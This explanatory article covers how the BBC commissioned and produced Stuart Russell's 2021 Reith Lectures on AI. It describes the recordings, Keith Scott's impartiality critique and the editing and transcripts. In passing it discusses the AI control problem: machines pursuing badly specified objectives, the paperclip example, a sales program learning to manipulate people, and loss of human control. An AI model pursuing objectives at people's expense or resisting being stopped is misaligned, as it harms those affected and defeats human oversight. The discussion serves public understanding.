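# How the BBC commissioned and produced the 2021 Reith Lectures on artificial intelligence

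## Why the BBC chose artificial intelligence and Stuart Russell

The Reith Lectures, named after the BBC's first director-general, John Reith, are a series of radio lectures that the BBC has broadcast almost every year since 1948. They air on Radio 4, the BBC's national speech station, and internationally on the World Service. In most years one speaker gives the whole series on one subject. In 2021 Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the lectures on "Living with Artificial Intelligence".

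### The purpose of the lectures and who commissions them

William Haley, then the BBC's director-general, announced the lectures in 1947 at the opening dinner of a summer school on school broadcasting. According to the New Zealand Listener's *Reith Lectures* (1947), the BBC planned to invite an acknowledged authority each year, in a field such as sociology, literature, history or economics, to study a subject and present the results in four to seven broadcasts. It would invite speakers a year ahead. The BBC hoped that "thoughtful selection of speaker and subject" would make the lectures the high point of its serious talks and, in time, a national institution. The first lecturer was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who gave six half-hour talks on individual liberty and social order.

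The aim is now usually stated more briefly. Nuffield College's notice *Nuffield Fellow Ben Ansell named the BBC’s 73rd Reith lecturer* (2023) gives it as improving "public understanding and debate about significant issues of contemporary interest". Understanding and debate can call for different speakers, because a debate needs somebody with a case to make, who may not be the fair guide that listeners need to understand a field.

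The BBC has invited both lecturers who explain a field and lecturers who provoke controversy. In *Listen & learn*, a Times Higher Education feature, Reisz (2009) credited the series with accessible overviews of young fields such as neuroscience and genetics. He also recalled the rows over Edward Norman, who attacked the Church of England in 1978, and Ali Mazrui, who argued a year later that nuclear weapons should spread to African states. Most lecturers had been academics, and Reisz thought the BBC had always struggled to look beyond white, male, Anglo-American ones. Choosing Russell, a British man with a chair at an American university, did little to change that.

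The BBC itself commissions the Reith Lectures, choosing both the subject and the speaker. The clearest evidence of who decides within the corporation is from 2023, when the Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell gave the lectures. *Everything is political, says Professor Ben Ansell*, by the university's writer Sarah Whitebloom, reports that Mohit Bakaya, the controller of Radio 4, invited him. Bakaya was already controller during the pandemic, so he very probably approved Russell too, but that is a guess based on the 2023 invitation. An undated Jewish Literary Foundation biography, *Hugh Levinson*, names Levinson as the lectures' editor and the BBC's head of Radio Current Affairs.

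Finding a lecturer can be difficult. The BBC broadcast no Reith Lectures in 1992, and it later said this was because it could not find anyone to give them.

### Earlier lectures on machines and minds

Russell's subject was newer to the series than it might seem, though two earlier lecturers had come close to it. One was the industrialist Leon Bagrit, who spoke on "The Age of Automation" in 1964. In a review of the lectures, *‘The Age of Automation’*, Wellens (1965) noted that Bagrit had kept entirely to non-technical matters: politics, education and the effect on people's way of life. Wellens also described him as both a leading authority on the technicalities of automation and its most ardent publicist. Russell was also both an expert and an advocate, but he was warning about the direction of his technology rather than promoting it as Bagrit had.

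In "Minds, Brains and Science" (1984), the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a computer program could never be enough, by itself, to give a machine a mind. Russell treated machine consciousness as irrelevant in his first lecture, according to the summary in the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. He was concerned with what machines do when people give them objectives, which is a question for engineers and governments whether or not Searle was right.

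*Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), published by Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes him as the first computer scientist to give the lectures. The list of past lecturers supports this, although Alec Broers, who spoke on "The Triumph of Technology" in 2005, was an engineer. Russell was also the first scientist since the physicist Stephen Hawking in early 2016. In between, the BBC had chosen a philosopher, a novelist, a historian, a judge and a central banker.

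### What Russell brought to the job

Russell wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. It was first published in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. The Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS* calls it the standard text, used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries. This credential was useful to a broadcaster about to give one person four programmes on a technical field, because nobody could easily dismiss Russell as an outsider if he criticised AI research.

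Russell was also a long-standing critic. The hosts of the podcast London Futurists say he has urged people to take advanced AI seriously for longer than perhaps any other prominent researcher. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, and in 2019 he set out his views for general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

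The BBC series closely followed Russell's argument. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. If they specify the objective badly, the machine has no way to detect the mistake, and the more capable it is, the more thoroughly it will pursue the wrong thing. Russell worries most about this in general-purpose AI, his term for AI that can quickly learn to do well across the full range of human tasks. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an essay on the lectures, lists the three design principles he proposes as a remedy: the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty matters most for control, because it gives the machine a reason to ask people what they want and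 to stop when they tell it to.

Russell had also campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, which locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. In 2017 he released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It shows swarms of palm-sized drones, each with a small explosive charge, hunting down student protesters and members of Congress. *Prospect* pointed out that building such weapons required only combining existing technologies, such as drones and facial recognition.

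So the BBC was choosing a speaker who had already taken a public position on at least two of the matters he would discuss. Keith Scott, a critic of the series, later objected that Russell was not a neutral choice. Prospect, however, judged that he kept a careful path between optimism and doom-mongering. Both judgements can be right, since Russell could hold firm views and still present them carefully.

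### The announcement of October 2021

In a notice published on 15 October 2021, CHAI said the lectures would examine what Russell would argue was "the most profound change in human history", as the world came to rely on "super-powerful AI". They would cover jobs, military conflict and human behaviour. Russell would argue that the current approach to AI was wrong, and that people who kept to it would have less and less control over AI as its influence on their lives grew. He would then propose a new model, in which machines learn about human preferences and defer to them. CHAI also announced that Anita Anand would chair the lectures, that they would be recorded in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, and that Radio 4 would air a companion series with Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry.

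CHAI is Russell's own centre, so it may have written the bolder sentences itself. Prolific North, a trade news site covering media and technology in the north of England, presented its story, *BBC Reith Lectures on living alongside AI to come from Manchester*, as a BBC announcement. Its sentence about where to hear the lectures matches CHAI's almost word for word, including the phrase "as well as available on BBC Sounds". Both evidently drew on one text, most likely written by the BBC. Only the practical details match, though. Prolific North described the theme more mildly, as the impact of AI on people's lives, and left out the claim about the most profound change in history.

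The four lectures divided the subject as follows.

- "The Biggest Event in Human History", in London, opened the series with the question of how AI could transform the world. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021) adds a further one: are fears of AI well founded, or can people learn to make it work for them?
- "AI in Warfare", in Manchester, dealt with whether AI would reduce civilian casualties or make weapons more lethal across the board.
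- "AI in the Economy", in Edinburgh, took up the effect of AI on jobs.
- "AI – A Future For Humans?", in Newcastle, held Russell's proposed new model. The theme, in the words of UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from Britain's public research funder, was "human control over increasingly capable AI systems".

The titles and questions give only the topic of the lectures, but the paragraph that CHAI published makes their thesis clear. In order, the lectures argue that the stakes are enormous, discuss two areas where they already show, and propose a repair. This is the argument of *Human Compatible*, with a lecture on weapons drawn from the campaign.

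The 2021 announcement described the present approach to AI as wrong, whereas the announcements for 1948 and 2023 did not indicate what the lecturer would conclude. The New Zealand Listener's *The Reith Lectures* (1948) reports the BBC's promise that Bertrand Russell would weigh liberty against social cohesion, with anarchy and tyranny as the opposing dangers. RadioToday's *BBC Radio 4 Reith lecturer announced as Ben Ansell for 2023* (2023) says Ansell would consider how to build political systems that work for everyone, and ask in each lecture how well societies are doing.

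The BBC kept some distance from Russell's claims, twice writing that "Russell will argue" a point. This is consistent with its standard of due impartiality, which requires impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the output, but not absolute neutrality. Listeners expect an authored lecture to give one person's view. The passing reference to a world increasingly reliant on "super-powerful AI" can be read as either part of Russell's case or background, and in 2021 many people in the field would have disputed the word "super-powerful".

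Some of them disputed the premise once the series was on air. Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at the University of Surrey, complained of an "implied assumption that we will lose control to machines" in the lecture of 15 December. In the University of Surrey's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), he argued that people have the power and the responsibility to design AI that leaves the final decision with them. Russell would hardly have disagreed, since his warning applied only if researchers carried on as they were, and his new model was designed to keep people in charge. The two differed over how likely people are to lose control under existing methods, and the announcement had included only Russell's view on that.

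### Stated reasons and likely ones

Neither CHAI nor Prolific North quoted anybody from the BBC on why it had chosen AI or Russell. They quoted only Russell, who told Prolific North's readers that AI was "ubiquitous in the media, yet the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few", and that he hoped to open a conversation about questions in which every human being had a stake. He had a practical grievance about the coverage. The journalist Danny Fortson found that Russell would not give an interview until the interviewer had agreed not to illustrate the article with pictures of the Terminator, the killer robot of the films. Four long programmes on Radio 4 offered a very different treatment of the subject, which explains why Russell was glad to accept but is not evidence of why the BBC asked him.

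The BBC gave an official reason for choosing Ansell as the 2023 lecturer. The University of Oxford's *Professor Ben Ansell named BBC Radio 4's 2023 Reith Lecturer* (2023) quotes Bakaya as saying that the lectures had "always sought to showcase the most interesting thinking around", and reports his praise for Ansell as an emerging voice with a distinctive view of the challenges ahead and what to do about them. No similar statement about Russell has been found in the press reports and university notices about his series. The BBC World Service's special programme *The Reith Lectures* may include one, since it interviewed that year's lecturer and the BBC executive who had commissioned him, but its listing does not identify the year.

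Bakaya's general approach to commissioning is better documented. In *Mohit Bakaya*, a profile Eastern Eye published during the pandemic, he said he wanted to "kick the tyres" on ideas before putting them in front of an audience, and the columnist Yasmin Alibhai-Brown compared pitching to him with sitting an oral exam. He also described Radio 4 as a public square where people with different views could listen to each other. The profile does not discuss Russell or AI. If Bakaya applied the same test to the 2021 lectures, Russell was well placed to pass it, because he had a finished argument that he had already tried out on readers of a popular book.

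The BBC may also have been attracted by a major technology that the Reith Lectures had never covered directly, and by an eminent British-born researcher who could explain it without jargon. Ansell's lectures suggest that a recent book helps, since they grew out of *Why Politics Fails*, which he had published earlier the same year. Russell's book was two years old by the time of the announcement. A sudden surge of public excitement is a weaker explanation. In December 2021, Prospect's examples of what AI could do were image recognition, translation and a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016. ChatGPT was still almost a year away. If the BBC followed Haley's plan of inviting speakers a year ahead, it had approached Russell in 2020.

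## Recording in four cities, with questions from the audience

The BBC toured Britain with Russell in the autumn of 2021, recording all four lectures in front of live audiences ahead of the December broadcasts. It had also toured the series in 2018, when it took the historian Margaret MacMillan as far as Canada, with an audience at each stop, according to RadioToday's *Reith Lectures go on tour with Margaret MacMillan* (2018).

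### Hosts, halls and tickets

The London host was the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which is based in the British Library. It suited a lecture on where AI might lead, because Turing himself had thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Prospect's essayist attended and noticed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the audience, but does not mention a question from him. Bostrom, who then headed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had long shared Russell's main concern, that machines might be given badly specified objectives. He is known for an extreme example, in which a super-intelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the Earth apart for raw material.

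The second lecture took place on 3 November in the Whitworth Hall, the University of Manchester's ceremonial hall. Keith Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a paper for a 2022 conference on cyber warfare, gives the date and place. No exact date has turned up for the other three recordings.

Much less is known about the Edinburgh recording. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and Prolific North named the city in October but not the hall, and no later account from an Edinburgh host has been found. If the BBC recorded the lectures in broadcast order, it recorded the Edinburgh lecture after 3 November.

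The National Innovation Centre for Data hosted the Newcastle lecture at its premises in The Catalyst, a building on the Newcastle Helix site. The centre dates from 2019, when the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Newcastle University each contributed £15 million. It runs joint projects with businesses to pass on data science skills, and UKRI hopes its work will lead to more sophisticated use of AI, among other benefits. Russell thought AI research was on the wrong course, but the centre's funders do not seem to have minded it hosting him. Kedar Pandya, a director at the research council, called the lecture "fascinating" and praised British strengths in AI and the government's first national AI strategy.

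Members of the public could attend. CHAI's notice of 15 October ended with a link for information about the lectures and "purchasing tickets". The BBC normally gives away tickets to its recordings, so CHAI, an American research centre, may have used "purchasing" loosely. Neither CHAI nor the hosts explained how the BBC allotted seats or how many it reserved for guests.

### Anand's part in the evening

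Anita Anand, a journalist and author, had chaired the Reith Lectures since 2018, when Sue Lawley stepped down after 17 years. According to Scott's account of the Manchester programme, Anand introduced the lecture, questioned Russell herself, and then chaired the audience discussion. All four lectures had a question session of this kind, which Scott calls brief.

The chair has more influence in this format than her airtime suggests. She has the first chance to press the lecturer on a weak point, decides who speaks next and for how long, and sets the tone. The Spectator Australia's reviewer thought Anand had misjudged the tone with MacMillan by breaking in before the talk with a question she was "dying to ask". The reviewer wondered whether this was a serious lecture or just a conversation, and found the audience's questions too soft because the questioners were not experts.

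Audience questions had annoyed critics long before 2021. In 2000 the BBC split the lectures between five speakers and the Prince of Wales, and invited questions from the hall and over the internet. Prospect's *Debasing Reith* objected that nobody could develop an argument in a single talk, and that the questions made the series even scrappier: "Superficiality was built in." By 2021 the BBC had gone back to a single lecturer but kept the questions. The Manchester audience also included expert questioners, whose absence The Spectator Australia had regretted three years earlier.

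### Who spoke in Manchester, and for how long

Scott timed the speakers in the Manchester programme. He gives Russell 42 minutes 41 seconds for the lecture and his answers, or 73.72% of the airtime, which implies a programme of about 57 minutes 54 seconds. He also lists ten audience members, who spoke for a total of 7 minutes 11 seconds, or 12.4%. That leaves about eight minutes for Anand and anything else on the recording, such as applause.

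| Who spoke | Time | Share of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, lecture and answers | 42 min 41 s | 73.7% |
| Three questioners from defence | 4 min 43 s | 8.1% |
| Seven other questioners | 2 min 28 s | 4.3% |
| Anand and everything else | about 8 min 2 s | 13.9% |

The three from defence were Air Commodore David Rowland, a head of strategy in the Ministry of Defence's Joint Forces Command, who spoke for 80 seconds; Steven Meers, head of the AI lab at the ministry's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), who spoke for 102 seconds; and Keith Dear, director of AI innovation at Fujitsu's defence and national security business, who spoke for 101 seconds. Together they spoke for 283 of the questioners' 431 seconds, or 66%. They averaged 94 seconds each, while the other seven questioners averaged 21. One of those seven was a technology entrepreneur, and Scott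 lists the affiliations of the other six as unknown.

All three were well qualified to challenge Russell if they chose to. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Steven Meers* describes Meers as an adviser to the highest levels of the Ministry of Defence on the opportunities and threats of AI. The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Dear gave evidence to its House of Lords inquiry on 20 April 2023. Russell appeared before the same committee eight weeks later. The BBC very probably invited the three, since people of this standing, all from one specialised field, are unlikely to have come to the Whitworth Hall through a ticket draw. The length of their turns suggests that the BBC wanted more from them than a quick question.

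The timings cover the programme, not the whole evening, so any cuts before broadcast could have changed the proportions. They also combine Russell's lecture with his replies, in which a good challenge might have forced him to qualify something. Scott does not report what the three defence specialists said, and a person can work for the Ministry of Defence and still agree with Russell about small anti-personnel drones. Of the four lectures, this one covered the subject on which professionals had the most obvious interest in opposing him. Nobody appears to have timed the other three, so the Manchester figures cannot represent the series.

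### Scott's objection

Scott, who works at De Montfort University, thought the lecture interesting, informative and well expressed, but also thought the BBC had given its most prestigious platform to one side of an argument. He was open about his own position, telling his readers, who were cyber-warfare researchers and practitioners, that Russell's conclusions ran against many of their opinions.

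Scott's first point concerns the speaker. Russell does not belong to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but he has worked with it for years. He narrated *Slaughterbots*, and was helping to promote a sequel in the year of the lectures. He had never worked directly with the military. Scott did not think any of this disqualified him, and said he should have as wide a platform as possible. But Scott objected that a Reith lecturer becomes the expert voice on the subject by default, and listeners may not realise that other informed people disagree. They may also conclude that the armed forces never think about the ethics of such weapons, although the Ministry of Defence had published a paper on human-machine teaming in 2018.

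Scott also felt that he had heard a lecture on why lethal autonomous weapons are bad, when the title had led him to expect one on the future role of AI in warfare. He expects armies to use AI mostly for duller work. He cites a count in which combat troops made up only 11% of the US Army's strength in Iraq in 2005. Most of the rest of an army moves supplies, repairs vehicles and treats the wounded, and AI can help with all of that. A driverless truck that carries ammunition between depots is much easier to engineer than a robot that fights, because soldiers can flatten the ground in advance and the truck isn't under fire.

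Scott also complained that Russell never discussed AI as an aid to commanders, even though it might shorten a war and save lives. Such a system might list an officer's options, set out the possible results of each, estimate how likely they are, and weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, while leaving the decision to the officer. Military planners could also simulate a battle many times before fighting it.

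Finally, Scott argued that the ten questioners gave the impression of a free exchange of views, but that Russell had almost three quarters of the airtime. Scott also did not know how the BBC had chosen the questioners and the audience, or what it had cut. He would have preferred a panel or a debate.

### How well the objection holds up

The complaint about airtime is the weakest part of the case. A lecturer is supposed to do most of the talking, and listeners could hear that Russell did. Scott partly concedes this when he notes that the programme was called a lecture, not a debate. He also cites the journalist Robin Lustig's complaint about "bothsidesism", giving two sides equal time even when their evidence is unequal. Scott's example is climate change, which is more settled than autonomous weapons, but the principle is still a reason not to judge fairness by speaking time. As for a panel,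 the BBC split the lectures among several speakers in 2000, and Prospect complained that none of them had time to make a case.

The BBC requires due impartiality. Under its editorial guidelines, which Scott quotes, whether impartiality is adequate depends on the subject and nature of the programme, what the audience is likely to expect, and any signposting that shapes those expectations. Scott is right that due impartiality is not true impartiality, but the BBC never claimed it was, and the useful question is whether this lecture met the BBC's own standard.

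The BBC has a strong case on audience expectations, because it has broadcast authored lectures for seven decades. The guidelines expressly allow artists, writers and entertainers to explore a subject from one perspective. A computer scientist does not fit easily into that list, but the general standard does not require absolute neutrality.

The BBC needs to label a lecture that takes sides on a current question of government policy more clearly than one on, say, the history of war. Russell was calling for global control of autonomous weapons while governments were negotiating about them in Geneva, and the British government opposed a binding ban. Russell described the government's position to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 15 June 2023, and found it odd that Britain should refuse to outlaw weapons it had promised never to use.

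The October announcement, with its even-handed question about civilian casualties, supports Scott's view of the labelling, but the BBC's programme description was much more explicit. Day (2022) quotes it in full in *AI in Warfare*. In its opening, Russell "warns of the dangers of developing autonomous weapon systems" and argues for a system of global control. The description also includes the opposing claim that AI will reduce civilian casualties. Anybody who read it knew both the real subject and the speaker's position, which is most of what Scott asked for. Listeners who hadn't read it had to rely on Anand's introduction, and Scott does not record whether she mentioned Russell's campaigning.

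The defence specialists answer part of the complaint. Listeners could hardly think the armed forces had no interest in the matter after hearing an air commodore and the head of Dstl's AI lab speak about it. But audience members can only respond to the lecture, and with a minute and a half each, none of the three could have laid out the case for AI in logistics or planning that Scott wanted to hear. He is right about this, though his argument is more against the breadth of the title than against the choice of Russell.

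Scott may also have overstated Russell's position. He takes Russell to want an end to all research in the field, which would also rule out research into defences. Russell told the Lords committee that his Reith lecture had not been about the general morality of defence research, and that people whose taxes pay soldiers to die for them can hardly refuse to help protect those soldiers. He added that a ban should cover the physical weapons, and above all their mass production, because trying to stop the spread of software was probably futile. If Russell made the same distinction in Manchester, Scott's charge of naivety applies to a broader ban than Russell proposed.

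There is a little evidence of how listeners took the lecture. In March 2022 the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group with many members at the University of Bristol, discussed it, and Day wrote up the session. Some members felt that Russell had presented small, cheap killer robots as if they already existed, when the ones on sale were larger and more expensive. Others thought his projection reasonable. Several were disappointed that he treated legal responsibility as more or less a solved problem, and some thought he had glossed over accountability, though Day acknowledged that this was not really the focus of the talk. The nine people listed as attending mostly worked with data, so they were better equipped to challenge Russell than the average Radio 4 listener. Still, they treated the lecture as one man's case and criticised it, which is not what Scott feared would happen.

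Scott asked who had selected the questioners and how, and his question remains unanswered. He worked from the recording and cites the published transcript, so the programme evidently did not explain this. Anand gave some of the questioners' jobs, which helped listeners judge what they were hearing, but they could not tell an invited guest from somebody who had applied for a ticket and put up a hand. One sentence in the introduction would have been enough to explain how the questioners were chosen.

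## Broadcast, editing and published transcripts

Radio 4 broadcast the four lectures on Wednesdays 1, 8, 15 and 22 December 2021. Russell gave the Manchester lecture on 3 November, five weeks before it aired on 8 December. That left the BBC plenty of time to edit the recording, take advice on it and prepare a transcript, but no account of how it used those weeks has been found.

Russell had very probably finished recording before any of the lectures went on air. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted a link to the first lecture, it wrote that he had "delivered four lectures across the UK", and UKRI dated all four recordings to "earlier this autumn". If so, he could not have used a later lecture to answer objections to an earlier broadcast.

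### The World Service and BBC Sounds

The dates of the World Service broadcasts are harder to establish. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in October that the World Service would carry the series, but gave no dates, and no World Service schedule for the 2021 lectures has been found. The best evidence that it did carry them is *The promises and perils of AI*, an episode of the World Economic Forum podcast Radio Davos, in which the host, Robin Pomeroy, told Russell that he had been listening to the lectures on both Radio 4 and the World Service. O'Donovan's *On My Wavelength*, a Daily Telegraph radio column of November 2022, listed that year's opening lecture for 9am on Radio 4 and 10.06am on the World Service, on the same Wednesday. The BBC may have done the same in 2021, but this is only a guess.

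People could also listen on BBC Sounds, the BBC's app and website for live radio, catch-up and podcasts. The first lecture went out at 9am on a working day, so many listeners must have caught up later. The New Statesman (2021) told its readers they could do so.

### The companion series

The geneticist Adam Rutherford and the mathematician Hannah Fry were to explore the themes of the lectures in the companion series on Radio 4. Radio 4 listeners already knew the pair from *The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry*, in which they investigated scientific questions.

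This series could have provided some of the discussion Scott wanted, because its guests could argue for their own views. But no listing or review naming them has been found, so it is unclear whether they disagreed with Russell or mostly helped to explain his ideas.

The BBC could easily have found a critic. Prospect's essay quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of machines running amok rest on two odd assumptions. One is that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of everything without testing it. The other is that an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter would wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. An example elsewhere in the essay partly counters Pinker's argument. Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, imagined a program told to sell more fertility treatment, which might learn to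 encourage people to put off having children. A program could do that without extraordinary powers, and its makers might never notice. An exchange between Pinker and Rahwan would have shown listeners fairly precisely where informed people disagree.

### What the BBC can change after a recording

Editors can shorten a lecture to fit its slot, cut questions or parts of answers, and remove stumbles or sentences that raise legal concerns. Most of these changes are harmless. Cuts to the discussion are more likely to mislead, because a lecturer's case looks stronger without the hardest audience question, and an answer sounds more certain without its qualifications.

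Very little is known about how the BBC edited Russell's lectures. The Manchester programme lasted about 58 minutes, but no record of how long the event ran has turned up, so it is unclear how much the BBC cut, if anything. Prospect's essayist attended the first lecture, and the essay, published three weeks after the broadcast, mentions no difference between the lecture and the programme. This is weak evidence that the BBC changed little, since the essay is about AI and its writer had no reason to compare them.

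There is a documented cut in the 2025 lectures, which the BBC made in much the same way as Russell's. Anita Anand still chaired them. *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, describes how Bregman, a Dutch historian, gave his final lecture to an audience in California on 11 November, two weeks before Radio 4 broadcast his first.

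He had given that first lecture in October at the BBC Radio Theatre in London, according to TheWrap's *Historian Flames BBC for Editing Out His ‘Corrupt’ Trump Comment*. Bregman (2026), in *The BBC censored this sentence. Bloomsbury refused to print it*, recalls working on the text with BBC editors for months and speaking to an audience of 500. A week before the broadcast, he learned by phone that people at the highest levels of the BBC were discussing one sentence, in which he called Donald Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history". Less than 24 hours before the broadcast, he heard that they would cut it. Radio 4 aired the lecture without the line on 25 November.

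The BBC confirmed the cut when journalists asked. The New Republic's *Trump Angrily Threatened to Sue BBC. Then Things Took a Darker Turn* quotes an emailed statement in which the BBC said it had removed one sentence "on legal advice". Earlier that month, Trump had threatened to sue the BBC for $1 billion over its editing of footage of his speech of 6 January 2021. The BBC admitted that its edit had given the misleading impression of a direct call for action, and several executives resigned. That dispute made the BBC's lawyers more important in the decision to remove the sentence.

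Bregman attributes the decision to fear of Trump, while the BBC attributes it to legal advice. Both can be right, because lawyers advise on such threats. Bregman's published text gives the legal explanation some support. Straight after the disputed line, he compared Trump to Caligula, the Roman emperor who wanted to make his horse a consul, and described the people around Trump as "loyalists, grifters, and sycophants". If the BBC removed only the disputed line, it kept those insults but cut a direct allegation of corruption against a named man, which is a much stronger basis for a libel claim.

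Cutting the line about Trump made it far better known. *Dutch writer accuses BBC of censoring his remarks on Trump* (Savage, 2025), in the Guardian, reported that the BBC had already received complaints. Two days later, *BBC tells staff they cannot quote cut Trump line* (Savage, 2025) reported that BBC presenters and journalists could not repeat it. The line appears on the cover of the British edition of Bregman's book of the lectures.

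None of this is evidence that the BBC cut anything from Russell's lectures in 2021. The 2025 decision concerned an accusation against a president who was already threatening to sue, and Russell's series is not known to have faced a comparable legal risk. The BBC did let him make strong claims about a powerful industry. In the first lecture, the New Statesman reported, he said that social media algorithms had "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". No complaint from Russell about the editing has turned up, and he would probably have noticed, as Bregman did, if the BBC had cut a sentence he cared about. The BBC could still have made routine trims for length, which he might well have agreed to or never mentioned.

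### The transcripts

The BBC published a transcript of each of Stuart Russell's lectures, adding to the Reith archive that Radio 4 had put online in June 2011. That archive had more than 240 lectures to listen to and transcripts going back to Bertrand Russell's lectures in 1948. Some recordings were missing from the BBC's library, so it asked the public for copies. It could offer only the text of a lecture if no recording survived.

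A transcript is not necessarily a full record of the event, however. Green (2025), in *How the BBC censored the line that Trump is “the most openly…”*, a post on a law blog, pointed out that Bregman's sentence was missing from the BBC's transcript as well as from the broadcast. If the BBC also based its 2021 transcripts on the edited programmes, they do not show what it cut. Identifying the cuts would require Russell's script, a separate recording or the recollections of someone who was in the hall. In 2025 readers could identify the cut because Bregman posted his own text. It is also unconfirmed whether the 2021 transcripts include the audience's questions.

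The transcripts were still useful for examining what Russell had said, and one reader used them within hours. Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, edits Humanist, an email discussion group for scholars who work with computing and the humanities. On the afternoon of 1 December he told its members that they could download the lectures with transcripts, and an hour later he posted a query. In *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, McCarty (2021) quoted a passage in which Russell said that AI researchers had applied to machines a definition of human intelligence that was "widely accepted" in the 1950s. According to this definition, the more likely people are to reach their objectives by acting as they do, the more intelligent they are. Russell had supported the definition with a quotation from Aristotle, on how people deliberate about means and not ends,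 but had given no source for the definition itself. McCarty asked whether anybody recognised the definition.

McCarty also objected that the definition requires a person to have objectives, presumably conscious ones, and requires those objectives to be achievable, which leaves out many kinds of intelligence that people value. He noted that Aristotle was writing about practical wisdom, which concerns only what is in our power. He also suspected that Russell had the history backwards, and that people had redefined their own intelligence using an idea suited to machines. Accepting that redefinition seemed to him the greatest danger of AI.

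No known reply identifies a source. Russell presents the standard model, in which people give a machine an objective, as an extension of what everybody already believed about human beings. If the definition was a later summary in his own words, that account of how his field began is weaker. His warning about badly specified objectives would still hold, since it depends on how engineers build machines and not on what anyone thought about people in the 1950s.

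Meanwhile, the definition was already spreading. In Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), published on 10 December, the reviewer repeated it and wrote that somebody had coined it at the start of AI research. Russell had actually said that AI researchers borrowed a definition already in wide use. This is a small error that a radio listener could easily make and could easily correct by checking a transcript.

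### Reviews, responses and the size of the audience

The Church Times reviewer was mainly interested in what the lecture implied about people. The same column covered a Radio 4 series on the online market in sperm donors, and the reviewer used Russell's definition to suggest that people, like a couple in the series who were running out of options, can also pursue an objective at the expense of everything else. The reviewer also mentioned Russell's example of social media, where the pursuit of clicks had produced a platform that set users against each other.

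Other press coverage was warm. The Daily Mail's *TODAY’S RADIO* gave the first lecture four stars in its listings for 1 December. The New Statesman called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", and wrote approvingly of Russell's short history of AI, from a draughts program that learned to beat its own creator in the 1950s to a self-driving Mercedes on the autobahn in 1987. Its verdict on the whole series was premature, because the review appeared in the issue dated 1 December and described only the first lecture in detail.

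Prospect's essay, published on the day of the last broadcast, was more searching. The essayist questioned whether anybody knows what general-purpose intelligence would be, and asked why people should want one machine that can design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred and teach a child to read, when separate tools might do. The essayist also thought it was a mistake to imagine robots replacing workers in a society that otherwise stays the same. Cars and factories changed where people lived and what rights they had, as well as how they worked.

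The University of Surrey responded to the third lecture, on the economy, on the day it was broadcast. Besides complaining about an assumed loss of control, Adrian Hilton agreed with Russell that AI might not be the answer to global warming but could help to tackle it, and saw a moral imperative to use it well in education and health care. Russell had argued, according to the World Socialist Movement's summary, that general-purpose AI would reduce employment in virtually every sector. Hilton's colleague Iis Tussyadiah, who headed the university's school of hospitality and tourism management, expected abundant leisure but thought people would remain in demand for work that depends on emotional and social relations. Tussyadiah also asked how AI might manage those who still had jobs serving other people.

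A university's same-day press release is good evidence that it thought journalists would be interested in the lecture and that its own AI institute might get some attention as a result. The release does not show how many people listened, and no audience figures for the series have been found for radio or BBC Sounds. The known responses appeared in a church newspaper, a tabloid, a left-wing weekly and a scholarly mailing list, among others, but nearly all are by people who review programmes or study technology for a living.
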